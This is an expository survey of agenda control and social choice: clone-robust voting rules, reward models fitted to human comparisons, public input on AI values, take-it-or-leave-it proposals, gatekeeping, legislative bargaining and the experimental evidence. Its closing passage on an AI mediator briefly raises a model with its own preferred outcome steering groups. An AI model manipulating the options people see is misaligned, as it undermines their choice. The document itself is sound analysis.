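Tideman looked for a rule that resists clones and also elects the Condorcet winner, whom the alternative vote may fail to elect. His ranked pairs rule compares the options two at a time and sorts the majorities from largest to smallest. It accepts each majority in turn unless that would create a cycle with those already accepted. In the five-delegate example, it first accepts B over C by five to nothing, then A over both by three to two, and A wins. Tideman proved that the rule is independent of clones except in some cases involving ties or equal margins. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removes these exceptions with a particular tie-breaking rule. The Schulze method, which compares chains of majorities by the smallest majority in each chain, is also independent of clones.

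These guarantees cover which camp wins, and a clone may still change which member of the camp does. Berker and colleagues give an example with twelve voters, in which *a*₁ and *a*₂ are clones:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | *a*₁, *a*₂, *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *a*₂, *a*₁, *b*, *c* |
| 4 | *b*, *c*, *a*₂, *a*₁ |
| 3 | *c*, *a*₂, *a*₁, *b* |

The alternative vote eliminates *a*₂, then *c*, and elects *a*₁ by eight votes to four, even though nine of the twelve voters prefer *a*₂ to *a*₁. A stricter condition, composition consistency, requires that a rule choose the best camp and then, when applied again within that camp, its best member. The alternative vote and the Schulze method fail this condition, while ranked pairs with Zavist and Tideman's tie-break passes. The difference could matter a great deal when the clones are two versions of a plan for a billion galaxies that outsiders can barely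 tell apart but one bloc regards as very different. But such a bloc would rank other plans between the two versions, so they would no longer count as clones.

Lotteries are another solution. Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. Adding a copy of B may take some first choices from B, but the combined chance that B or its copy wins stays the same. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery beats it on average when voters compare an option drawn from each. It puts all the probability on a Condorcet winner if there is one, and in the three-bloc cycle it gives bliss, wilderness and settlement a one-in-three chance each. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that exact clones leave a maximal lottery unchanged, but approximate clones can alter it, however close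 the approximation.

These rules select only from the options on the ballot, so none of them can restore an option that the chair left out. If all five delegates would have preferred to turn the galaxy into a nature reserve with a few research stations, but nobody listed that plan, each rule still selects A or B. Tideman's conditions apply when one clone is removed and at least one other remains, but not when the last version of a plan is removed. They also don't cover duplicate voters. If one of three equal blocs enters as two claimants, its chance of being picked under random dictatorship rises from one in three to one in two.

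### Comparison sets in AI training

The set of options also matters when developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. When people disagree, fitting a single reward model to all their choices amounts to holding an election among the answers, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls "the hidden ballot in the loss function".

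The voting rule is close to Borda's. In the usual reward model, the probability that someone prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))), where *r* is the score. If there is unlimited data and each answer can be given any score, the best-fitting scores make every answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the answers by how often people prefer them to a random answer from the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues trace this result through several rediscoveries since 1929.

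If the five delegates were annotators comparing answers A, B and C, each answer's average win rate against the other two would be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, respectively. The reward model would rank B first, as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace divided judgments with the majority judgment, so the fitted scores rank answers by how many majority contests they win. That practice would put A first.

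Language models produce many near-duplicates because they tend to write the same few answers in many wordings. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer sufficiently similar to an existing one barely changes any score. They prove that the standard method is not robust and propose a weighted version that is. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

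In one example, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain answers at three of the corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer, 0.1 away from it, reduces the first two weights only to about 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its copy share the remaining 0.42, most of which goes to the copy.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method scored descriptions of romance highest on the original data, but scored descriptions of art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted method's scores stayed roughly the same. The simulation used only one prompt and no human annotators. It shows that the problem can arise,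 but the researchers say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

The proof assumes that people are almost indifferent between near-copies. In that case, copies do little for the original and mainly help whichever answers do well against it. But if everybody prefers the original to its copy, as they prefer B to C in the five-delegate example, weighting may not be enough to correct for the copy. If A has half the weight and B and C a quarter each, B still leads A by 0.575 to 0.55, counting each answer's comparison with itself as a half.

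The weights also depend on how the designer measures similarity and defines the space of possible answers. Halpern and colleagues observe that instead of finding duplicates, the designer must now specify which answers count as close. One designer might treat "reduce suffering" and "prevent all suffering" as two wordings of one value, while a person who holds the second view might see a fundamental difference.

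Leaving an answer out of the comparisons is less final than leaving an option off a ballot, because a reward model also scores answers that nobody compared. But those scores are extrapolations, and the original language model also limits which answers can become common. In the standard method's ideal solution, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by an exponential function of its score, so an answer that the original model almost never wrote remains rare unless its score is very high.

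Researchers have proposed training on maximal lotteries or on several reward models at once, which would make the voting rule more explicit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of these links between voting theory and training appear only in preprints and are not settled practice.

### Public input on AI values

Some developers have asked the public what values their models should follow. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can submit their own. They contributed 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

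The public supplied most of the options, but the organisers controlled the list at three points. They wrote the first statements, which showed participants what sort of proposal to make. They removed submissions that they considered hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible. After the vote, Anthropic's researchers selected statements with enough support across opinion groups, merged similar ones, and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers.

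Merging similar statements was a sensible protection against clones. Anthropic's training method draws a principle at random for each comparison, so a principle that appeared in three wordings would have three times the influence of one that appeared once. Removing a statement as infeasible or irrelevant is a stronger power than merging, because no later vote can bring the statement back. Halpern and colleagues note that even after the public has settled the text, someone must use discretion when its principles conflict.

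OpenAI gave the public a narrower set of options in its 2025 collective alignment work. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank model-written answers to contested prompts, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Participants could explain their rankings, but OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied the answers. Its staff then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and decided which to adopt. If every participant disliked all the answers to a prompt, they could say so in their comments, but the rankings would still produce a winner.

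Both exercises began after the company had decided to build the model. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list earlier decisions the public might have a view on, including whether to build a system for a given use at all, which data to collect, who labels the data and what the training should reward. They write that a few people currently make many of these choices centrally. They argue that the public could contribute at every stage, sometimes through organisations that represent it on technical questions, and recognise that somebody must then decide how much weight to give each group's preferences. They want that decision to be democratic too, and suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers, but leave open who would choose its members.

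## Gatekeepers and take-it-or-leave-it proposals

Many collective decisions are made by a single vote on one proposal. Somebody drafts the proposal, the voters accept or reject it, and the default takes effect if they reject it. The drafter can benefit from this arrangement even without a majority cycle. When the options lie along a line and the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, the result can still be far from what the median voter wants.

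### One offer, yes or no

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled referendums on local school budgets, which 22 American states held at the time. The agenda setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that will pass, perhaps out of a sincere belief in education. The setter knows how everyone will vote and makes a single offer.

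The same reasoning applies to other quantities. Suppose a group must decide what percentage of a cluster of galaxies to open to settlement, and each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. The median voter wants 50, the setter wants 100, and the default is 20. The default is 30 points below the median voter's ideal, so they will accept any proposal less than 30 points above it, as will everyone who wants more than 50. The setter can therefore propose 79 and win a majority.

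| Default | Highest result the setter can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 100 |
| 20 | Just under 80 |
| 40 | Just under 60 |
| 50 | 50 (no change) |
| 70 | 70 (no change) |

When the default is below what the median voter wants, a lower default lets the setter demand more. If three voters want 40, 50 and 60 and the default is 0, two of them vote for 99, although all three would rather have 60. In a similar example from Romer and Rosenthal, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will approve, and if it is bad enough, they approve a sum that all of them think is too high. The median voter cannot hold out for a better offer, because nobody else may make one.

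Voters may therefore do better by letting the setter have something without a vote. If the law allowed settlement of 40 per cent of the galaxies without a vote, 40 would become the default and the final figure would fall from 80 to 60. Romer and Rosenthal used this point to criticise "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their whole budgets at least every five years. They warned that agencies might get more money for programmes that most legislators were unwilling to lose, because the alternative would be no programme at all. A ban on using any distant galaxy until voters approve a plan could likewise help whoever drafts the plan.

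The setter does not usually control the default. In Oregon, state law based each school district's default on its 1916 tax base, increased by 6 per cent a year, and in many districts this formula gave a default of zero.

A setter who is unsure what voters will accept has to be more careful. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) considers a single offer to voters who hold private information. The setter chooses between a modest proposal that will pass either way and a bolder one that will pass only if the facts favour it. In the settlement example, suppose the median voter's ideal may be 40 instead of 50. A proposal just under 60 passes in both cases and gains the setter 40 points over the default. A proposal just under 80 gains 60 points if the ideal is 50 but fails if it is 40. If each point is worth the same to the setter, the risk is worth taking only when the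 chance that the ideal is 50 exceeds two-thirds.

Further rounds of voting would not help the setter here, because when policies lie on a single line and the current policy is already past the median voter's ideal, no majority will vote to move it further away.

### Committees that can only block

When the default is 70, a majority would prefer 50, but the setter makes no proposal and nobody else can. In 1983 the economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay studied committees with this power to block change. Such a committee can keep a matter from reaching the full assembly, in which case the default stands. If the committee releases the matter, a closed rule requires the assembly to accept or reject the committee's text as it is, while an open rule lets members amend it. When the options lie on a single line, amendments under an open rule lead to the median voter's ideal.

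Suppose the committee wants 30, the median voter in the assembly still wants 50, and everyone looks ahead.

| Default | Result under an open rule | Result under a closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (committee releases) | 30 (committee releases) |
| 20 | 20 (committee blocks) | 30 (committee releases) |
| 40 | 40 (committee blocks) | 40 (committee blocks) |

If the default is 20 and the rule is open, the committee knows that releasing the matter will lead to 50, which is 20 points from its ideal. The default is only 10 points away, so the committee blocks a change that a majority wants. It does the same for every default between 10 and 50.

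A closed rule gives the committee more control than an open rule does. With a default of 20, it also gives the majority a better result, because the committee can propose 30 without risking an amendment, and a majority prefers 30 to 20. With a default of 0, the majority does better under an open rule.

A veto over the final text can serve both sides better than a right to keep the matter off the floor. If the default is 20, a committee with only a veto would accept anything between 20 and 40, so the assembly could amend the text to 39, which both the committee and the median voter prefer to 20. In *Gatekeeping*, Crombez and colleagues conclude more generally that gatekeeping is inferior to giving the same actor a veto. They call it a puzzle that any assembly that writes its own rules would choose gatekeeping.

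Committees in the United States Congress have had some power both to block bills and to make take-it-or-leave-it proposals. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), Shepsle and Weingast trace much of committees' influence to the conference that reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill. Committee members who sit on the conference can undo amendments they dislike, so they risk less by letting a bill out of committee. A majority of House members can also force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, which limits the committee's power to block it.

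### One issue at a time

Committees with separate subjects can also prevent the instability that the chaos theorems describe. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered a legislature that votes on one issue at a time, gives each committee its own subject, and limits which amendments the assembly may consider. The result can be a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that is stable because of the rules even though some majority would prefer another.

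Suppose three delegates must divide 200 galaxies among wilderness, research and settlement. Each prefers the plan whose wilderness and research figures have the smallest straight-line distance from the delegate's ideal figures.

| Delegate | Wilderness | Research | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 70 |

If the delegates vote first on wilderness and then on research, they choose the median figure each time. This gives 50 galaxies to each and leaves 100 for settlement. No majority wants to change either figure alone, but delegates 1 and 2 would both prefer 45 for wilderness and 47 for research. Delegate 1 gains from the cut in wilderness, delegate 2 gains from the cut in research, and each gains more than they lose. A rule against amendments that affect both subjects prevents this deal.

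Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice*, argue that real legislatures are stable because of restrictions like these, not because of vote trading. But when groups care about different things, the restrictions prevent the kind of trade that lets both of Forethought's groups get nearly everything they want.

Whoever defines the issues also has power over the outcome. Suppose one committee instead decides how many galaxies to keep from settlers in total, and the other decides how many more galaxies should go to wilderness than to research. The delegates' preferred totals are 100, 70 and 130, so the median is 100. Delegate 1 wants 60 more galaxies for research than for wilderness, while the other two each want 30 more for wilderness, so the median is 30 more for wilderness. The same delegates now choose 65 galaxies for wilderness and 35 for research.

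### Parties that keep bills off the floor

Lasting political parties would be hard to explain if majorities shifted as freely as the instability theorems suggest. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* treats structure-induced equilibrium as the best-known reply. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins see the majority party in the House of Representatives as a cartel that controls procedure. The party has positive agenda power when it can bring its own bills to a vote and restrict amendments, and negative agenda power when its leaders can refuse to schedule bills that most of the party dislikes, even if those bills would pass.

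In a hypothetical assembly of 101 members, the median member wants 50. The majority party has the 51 members with the highest ideals, and its own median member wants 70. Under an open rule, any bill that reaches the floor ends at 50. The party's median member prefers any default between 50 and 90 to that result, so the leaders keep bills off the floor when the default is in that range. A default of 80 therefore survives although most of the assembly prefers 50. Since 26 members are a majority of the party, just over a quarter of the assembly can be enough to block a bill.

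The theory's weak point is that moderate members of the majority party could join the minority and force a vote. Cox and McCubbins reply that these members also benefit from a strong party, through its reputation with voters and the posts its leaders distribute. This is plausible for politicians who must win elections together, but less so for advocates of different value systems who meet once to divide space and have no shared career to protect.

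### Dividing a fixed stock

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models proposers chosen by chance rather than a permanent setter or committee. An odd number of members, *n*, divide a fixed stock by majority vote. In each round, a lottery with equal chances picks one member to propose a division, and under a closed rule the others accept or reject it. If the proposal fails, a new round begins. A share in the next round is worth *d* times as much as the same share now, where the discount factor *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience.

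The proposer's share follows in four steps:

1. Before the lottery, all members are in the same position. If they agree at once and share out the whole stock, each expects 1/*n* on average.
2. A member who helps to reject a proposal must wait a round for that expected share, which is worth *d*/*n* now. An offer of *d*/*n* is therefore enough to win their vote.
3. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides their own. They offer *d*/*n* to that many members and nothing to the rest.
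4. The proposer keeps 1 − *d*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

| Members | Proposer's share if *d* = 1 | Each partner's share if *d* = 1 | Proposer's share if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| 101 | 50.5% | 1.0% | 75.2% |

In the largest group, 50 members get about 1 per cent each and another 50 get nothing. Everyone had the same chance of proposing, so the procedure is fair before the lottery, but that may matter little if the group holds only one lottery to divide all of space. If proposals needed unanimous support and *d* were 1, the proposer would have to offer every other member 1/*n* and keep only 1/*n*.

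A better chance of proposing can be a disadvantage. Suppose three perfectly patient members have at most two rounds, and their chances of proposing are 40, 30 and 30 per cent in each. In the last round, the proposer would take everything, so to win a member's vote in the first round, a proposer must offer a share equal to that member's chance of proposing in the second. The two members with 30 per cent seek each other's votes because the third member would require a larger share. The member with 40 per cent gets 70 per cent of the stock when picked to propose and nothing otherwise, an average of 28 per cent, while each of the others averages 36 per cent.

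Uncertainty about who will propose next can also limit the first proposer's power. Suppose A proposes in the first of two rounds and everyone knows that B will propose in the second. If A's proposal fails, B will take everything, so C accepts 1 per cent from A, who keeps 99. Ali and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Ali, Bernheim and Fan that the first proposer can take the entire stock under a closed rule if members can predict even a modest amount about who will have bargaining power later. A fixed rota of chairs can therefore give the first chair much more power than a lottery would, even if the rota looks fairer.

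The formula also assumes stationary strategies, meaning members act the same way whenever they face the same situation, whatever happened before. Baron and Ferejohn prove that without this assumption, any division can be an equilibrium if there are at least five members and they are sufficiently patient. For example, members can agree on an equal split, reject any other proposal, and give nothing to whoever made it. Delegates who remember each other's actions may be able to hold a greedy proposer to an equal share if they expect each other to carry out the punishment.

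### When others can amend

Under the open rule in this model, a second randomly chosen member either endorses the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or offers an amendment. Baron and Ferejohn concluded that this leads to more equal divisions but may delay agreement. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found a gap in their analysis, which assumed that members who would vote for a proposal would also endorse it. A member with a small share might amend the proposal if given the chance, but vote for it if someone else endorsed it, because rejecting it would mean starting again. The proposer therefore needs to make generous offers to only a few members.

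With 51 members and *d* close to 1, the proposer keeps 51 per cent under a closed rule. Under an open rule, the member whose proposal finally passes keeps 27 per cent and gives 5.4 per cent to each of seven members who would endorse it and about 2 per cent to each of 18 others who would only vote for it. The remaining 25 get nothing. Only seven of the 50 possible amenders would endorse any given proposal, so talks last about six extra rounds on average, rather than the one extra round Baron and Ferejohn had predicted. Because others usually replace the first proposal, the right to make it is worth only 5.4 per cent on average.

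Delay can cancel the benefit of a more equal division. When *d* is 0.5, the first proposer's average payoff falls from 75.5 per cent of the stock under a closed rule to 9.6 per cent under an open one, but the other members also lose slightly because waiting destroys two-thirds of the total value. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small, representative committee bargain under an open rule, then putting its plan to the full assembly under a closed one. They acknowledge that other equilibria may exist. Their suggestion also depends on someone choosing a representative committee.

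An open rule also does little good unless people other than the setter can write amendments. Ali and colleagues show that open and closed rules lead to the same outcome when a single setter makes every proposal in real time.

### What an admission rule confers

The powers to propose, to block and to set the default differ in how much they can change the result. In the settlement example, with a default of 20 and a median of 50, a setter who makes the only proposal can get almost 80. Someone who can only block can keep the result at 20, which is no use to anyone who dislikes 20. Setting the default has no effect if the assembly can freely propose and amend, because it will choose 50 whatever the default is. But lowering the default from 20 to 0 lets a setter get almost 100 instead of almost 80, and if there is a gatekeeper, the default may be the result.

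A gatekeeper who decides which value systems to admit mainly has the power to block, but blocks claimants instead of proposals. This power can be stronger than a committee's power to keep the default in place. Suppose five claimants want to settle 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the galaxies, and a gatekeeper bars the first two. The median rises from 50 to 70, and so does the outcome under an open rule. If a setter makes the only proposal and the default is 20, the remaining claimants will approve even 100 by two votes to one. The gatekeeper has changed the result without drafting a proposal, though it can form majorities only from the claimants who apply.

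Claimants already in the negotiation also have a direct reason to keep others out. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, five equal claimants each expect a fifth of the stock, but if two are excluded, the other three each expect a third. An excluded claimant can't make proposals, and it has no vote that a proposer might offer a share to win. Under a unanimity rule, admission would also give it a veto, so the existing claimants would have even more reason to keep it out.

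How easily a gatekeeper can exclude a value system depends on whether value systems are admitted by default. If they are excluded until someone admits them, the gatekeeper can keep one out by doing nothing. If they are included until a majority votes to remove them, someone has to propose the removal and win the vote.

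## How much power agenda setters have in experiments and legislatures

The theorems show what a setter could achieve if voters behaved in a certain way. It is hard to tell from legislatures alone how much real setters achieve, because nobody can observe members' true preferences or rerun a vote under different rules. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set members' preferences by paying each one according to which option wins, then change the procedure while those preferences stay fixed. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, argues that such experiments gave the first more than circumstantial evidence that institutions matter in committees. He adds that the abstract theories predicted some results well and others badly, depending on the preferences and on procedural details.

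### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to vote on the size and makeup of its aircraft fleet. They had their own preferences and helped design the agenda, splitting the decision into a series of votes that they expected to end in the fleet they favoured. In 1977 they reported that the club had chosen that fleet. The club was making a real decision, but it did so only once, under one agenda, and Levine and Plott were reporting a result they had tried to bring about.

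Plott and Levine therefore turned to laboratory committees in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). Each vote split the remaining options into two groups and eliminated one group. In the model, voters could decide between the groups in three ways: choosing the one with their favourite option, avoiding the one with their least favourite, or choosing the one with the higher average value.

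Suppose the three blocs that disagreed about a galaxy first vote between settlement and a pair of options, bliss and wilderness. Hedonists choose the pair and traditionalists choose settlement, whether they follow their favourite or avoid their least favourite. For preservationists, the pair contains both their favourite (wilderness) and their least favourite (bliss). If they follow their favourite, the pair survives and bliss wins the next vote. If they avoid their least favourite, settlement wins immediately. An agenda setter who knows every bloc's ranking may therefore still fail without knowing how voters judge a pair that mixes options they like and dislike.

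*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up study, says the experiments left little doubt that an agenda can strongly affect a committee's choice, but notes that conversations in those earlier committees were severely restricted. Delegates negotiating over space would presumably talk a great deal. Plott and Levine themselves claimed control only "within a range of circumstances" whose limits they did not know.

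### Committees without an unbeaten option

Morris Fiorina and Plott tested what happens when nobody controls the agenda. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), five-person committees chose a point in a two-dimensional space by majority vote, and each member's payment depended on how close the result was to an ideal point the experimenters assigned. Only some committees had a core, meaning a point that no majority would replace.

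When a core existed, it predicted the results better than any rival theory that Fiorina and Plott compared. Outcomes without a core were still much more predictable than some theorists had expected. This is good evidence that committees left to themselves don't end up just anywhere in the space, but it is weaker evidence about agenda control, because these committees had no setter to lead them along McKelvey's chain of votes.

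Committees playing for high stakes also behaved quite differently from those playing for low stakes. Fiorina and Plott used this result to question experiments that give people little reason to care. The result also makes it risky to apply their own findings, which came from experiments with modest cash payments, to a decision about galaxies.

Later work weakened the case for the core. *Experiments on the Core* (1981) reports that when committees could discuss their choices openly, their decisions did not depend only on whether a core existed. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had each committee make many decisions. Results moved away from the core over time, and removing the core had no noticeable effect. The original finding may therefore apply better to groups that meet once than to groups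 that keep working together.

*Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared simple majority procedures with closed rules and found that the core predicted outcomes fairly accurately under both. This supports the idea that controlling procedure is an advantage, since an outcome has to survive fewer challenges when only some people can make proposals. If one member controls all proposals, the core always includes that member's favourite outcome, but it may also include many others, so a result in the core may not be the one the member wanted.

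### Proposers who settle for less

Economists once expected a government department with sole control of proposals to get its favourite among the budgets the legislature preferred to the status quo. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) tested this prediction on small voting bodies. The agenda setter's monopoly gave it a good bargaining position but did not let it impose its favourite.

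Setters may hold back out of fairness, or because they have learned that voters reject offers they consider greedy. In a negotiation over space, a fair-minded setter would be generous even to claimants who cannot retaliate, whereas a setter who fears rejection would be generous only to those whose votes it needs.

Experiments mainly point to rejecting Baron and Ferejohn's model, in which a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a fixed stock. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) compared the model with Gamson's law, which says that coalition partners share benefits in proportion to the votes they bring. For instance, parties with 45, 45 and 9 votes have equal real power because any two of them form a majority, but Gamson's law would give the smallest party much less than the others.

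The model predicted the direction of changes better than Gamson's law did. But proposers had much less power than it predicted, because partners refused the small shares that they accept in the model.

*Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) compares this model with demand bargaining, in which members take turns stating the share they want until a majority's demands fit within the total. With five equal and perfectly patient members, this model predicts 60 per cent for the proposer and 20 per cent for each of two partners, while demand bargaining predicts a third for each of the three coalition members. In the laboratory, changing the rules moved shares in the predicted direction, but by less than the theories implied. Under both procedures, the laboratory results also resembled data from real coalition governments, so such data may not reveal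 which procedure the governments used.

Pooled data from majority-rule experiments on the Baron-Ferejohn model through 2018 give little support to its prediction of how large a share the proposer gets. After a failed vote, members often punish the proposer and those who backed the proposal. The model's standard solution rules out such punishment by assuming that people ignore the past.

### School budgets and road projects

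The main prediction of Romer and Rosenthal's single-offer model is that a worse default lets officials obtain a larger budget. They later tested this in Oregon's school districts, where state law, not the officials, set each default. They concluded in 1982 that spending fitted the model of a budget-maximising setter better than it fitted the median voter's wishes. The size of the default mattered less once it was too small to keep the schools open, because parents then faced closure if the budget failed, whatever the default's exact size.

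The main weakness of the Oregon evidence is that districts with low defaults may have differed from others in ways that also affected school spending. Still, the Oregon case is probably the closest real one to a take-it-or-leave-it charter for distant galaxies.

The economist Brian Knight (2005) studied Congress's 1991 and 1998 highway bills, which set aside money for named projects. Members of the House committee that drafted the bills secured more project spending for their districts than other members did, as models of proposal power predict. But politicians from districts that badly want roads also have the most reason to join that committee, so some of the extra money could reflect demand for roads rather than proposal power.

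In *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016), Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler used decades of data to compare federal spending in the same member's district before and after the member gained or lost a committee post. Seats on important committees brought little additional money. Chairs of the Appropriations subcommittees did get more for their constituents, but only from programmes their own subcommittee controlled.

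Knight's results can still be right, since a list of named road projects leaves more room for favours than a federal budget that spends much of its money by formula. Berry and Fowler's comparison better separates power from demand, and it suggests that the chair has much more control than the committee as a whole. But it measures only money for home districts, so it would not capture a chair's use of the post to block a bill or change national policy.

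### Roll rates in the House

The best-known evidence for Cox and McCubbins's theory that the majority party acts as a cartel is the roll rate, which measures how often a party is "rolled", meaning that a bill passes even though most of the party's members vote against it. Cox and McCubbins found that the majority party in the House of Representatives was rolled on only a small percentage of final votes, far less often than the minority party.

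Keith Krehbiel objected, in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007), that such a gap can appear even if parties have no power. For example, suppose 101 members have ideal points at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100. The majority party holds the 67 seats from 34 to 100, and the minority holds the rest. Nobody controls the schedule, and every bill moves policy from its default to the median member's ideal, 50.

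| Party | Median of the party | Defaults at which the party is rolled | Approximate roll rate if defaults are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 67 | Between 50 and 84 | 34% |
| Minority | 16.5 | Anything below 50 | 50% |

The majority loses less often simply because its members are closer, on average, to the middle of the chamber. A low roll rate is therefore not enough to show that leaders block bills. The example does not produce a rate close to zero, but it would if few defaults lay between 50 and 84. Earlier Congresses might already have moved most of those policies to the middle. Nobody can check this from the votes alone, because bills that never reached the floor were never voted on.

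Roll rates also depend on when leaders hold votes. Lindstädt and Vander Wielen's *Dynamic Partisanship* found that as House elections approach, members vote with their party less often and parties schedule fewer votes that divide the two sides. The roll rate could therefore change as an election nears even if no one's formal power does.

A change in the rules is a better test. In 1988 Colorado's voters approved a measure that required committees to vote on every bill and limited the majority party's control of the floor schedule. In *Party Power or Preferences?* (2010), Cox, McCubbins and Thad Kousser compared the legislature before and after the change and concluded that the powers the majority party lost had tilted results in its favour. Colorado may have changed in other ways at the same time, but Krehbiel's objection has less force here because members' preferences are unlikely to have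 shifted as abruptly as the rules did.

### Riker's cases and Mackie's replies

The political scientist William Riker believed that manipulation had shaped much of American history. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) and *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he described politicians who avoided defeat by introducing a new issue, reordering the votes or voting against their own preferences. He argued that if majorities often cycle, we can learn little from the winning option about what the people want. Gerry Mackie went through Riker's cases one by one in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that Riker had misjudged the preferences in nearly all of them.

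Riker and Mackie disagreed, for example, about the presidential election of 1860, which Abraham Lincoln won with about 40 per cent of the popular vote against three opponents. Riker saw evidence of a cycle, while Mackie thought Stephen Douglas would have beaten each of the others in a two-way popular vote. In either case, the number of candidates did not decide the result, and the rule for turning votes into a president mattered more. Lincoln would still have won a majority of the Electoral College if his opponents had combined their votes in every state.

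The Powell amendment allows a closer test, because the House recorded votes on two of the three relevant comparisons. In 1956 it considered a bill giving federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed denying the money to segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment by 225 votes to 192, then defeated the amended bill by 224 to 194. Riker argued that Republicans who opposed any federal aid had voted for the amendment to drive away southern Democrats, who would otherwise have supported the bill.

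The final vote shows that a majority preferred no bill to the amended bill. The amendment caused the bill's defeat only if a majority would have preferred the original bill to no bill, and members never voted on that choice.

| Original bill against no bill | Amended bill against original bill, if all voted sincerely | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original wins | Amended wins | A majority cycle, so the order of votes mattered |
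| Original wins | Original wins | The original was the Condorcet winner, and strategic voting defeated it |
| No bill wins | Either | No bill was the Condorcet winner, and the amendment made no difference |

Riker's claim of a cycle requires the first row to be correct. If the second row is correct instead, there was no cycle, but the manipulation still succeeded. Mackie's position requires the third row. John Gilmour reached the same conclusion in a 2001 article that he called an "obituary" for the Powell amendment cycle, arguing that the original bill did not have a majority either.

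The figures are not enough to settle the matter. The amended bill would have passed if 16 of its opponents had changed sides, and there were many more southern Democrats than that. But 16 is a net figure, and some of those southerners opposed federal involvement in schools with or without a condition about segregation. The third row seems the most likely, and Riker's case is at best unproven, because he had to assume a majority that nobody counted.

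More systematic studies also suggest that such tactics seldom succeed. In 1999, John Wilkerson found that "killer amendments", which opponents add to a bill to defeat it, rarely if ever caused bills to fail in Congress. Legislators can usually see what their opponents are trying to do and vote accordingly.

Mackie shows that Riker's evidence for cycles is poor, which fits the survey data from modern elections. This weakens the case for agenda power less than it may seem to, because agenda setters can have power without a cycle. The Oregon officials did, and so does a committee that keeps a popular bill off the floor.

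### AI systems that write or order the options

AI systems can now draft proposals for a group and select which ones its members see. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model as a mediator for small groups discussing British political questions. Participants wrote their opinions. The model drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and used those predictions to select which drafts the group saw. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the model revised it.

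The project involved more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided after the discussion. The model had considerable power for an agenda setter, since it wrote all the options and narrowed them down before anyone voted. Participants could object to a draft but could not put their own on the ballot. The model was trained to find statements that people would endorse, so the study does not show how far a model with a preferred outcome could have moved the groups.

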